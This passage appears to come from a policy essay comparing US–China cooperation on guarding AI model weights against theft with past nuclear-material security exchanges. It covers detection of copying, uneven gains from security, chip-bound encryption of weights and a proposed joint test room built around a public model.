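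That conclusion applies only partly to protocols for guarding model weights, because the likely thieves are different. The United States did not need Russia's uranium for bombs, and both governments feared theft by criminals, terrorists and desperate employees. With AI, American officials worry most about China stealing from American labs, and China presumably has similar worries about American spies. If American engineers told their Chinese counterparts exactly how they protect model weights, they would be informing the attacker they most want to keep out.

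Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of uranium. Smirnov left less uranium behind, so a careful stocktaking would have exposed him. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a stocktaking would find nothing missing. A treaty that required prompt notice of theft would therefore depend on labs catching the transfer as it happened. The warning might also go to the thief, as with the 2026 incident channel.

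The two sides also don't gain equally from better security. Russia didn't gain a technological lead over the United States by securing its plutonium. But if one country has better AI models, stronger security everywhere helps it keep its lead, and the other loses a chance to catch up. Each government would also make its own spies' work harder by helping the other.

These differences mostly concern theft by states. Both governments also have reason to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, and many of the methods for stopping them are already public. American and Chinese engineers could therefore discuss how to catch a bribed employee without discussing how to stop each other's intelligence agencies. Such talks would not keep criminals and terrorists from getting models whose weights Chinese companies publish, because anyone can download those.

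A lock for AI could follow Ding's rule. A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on approved chips, which would make a stolen copy useless unless the thief also got the key. Governments could publish the general method and let each country build its own version. No country would have to trust a rival's hardware, which might contain a back door, or reveal where it kept its keys.

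The Beijing demonstration suggests a modest first step. American and Chinese engineers could set up a secure server room around a model anyone can already download, then test the access rules, the seals and the alarms for data leaving the room. The room would contain nothing worth stealing, unlike the 1998 vault, which held real nuclear material. The engineers would need to agree on the scope in advance, and each government should state in writing that it had approved the work and what it expected to gain. Hecker's colleagues were still trying to get such a statement years after their exchange had ended.
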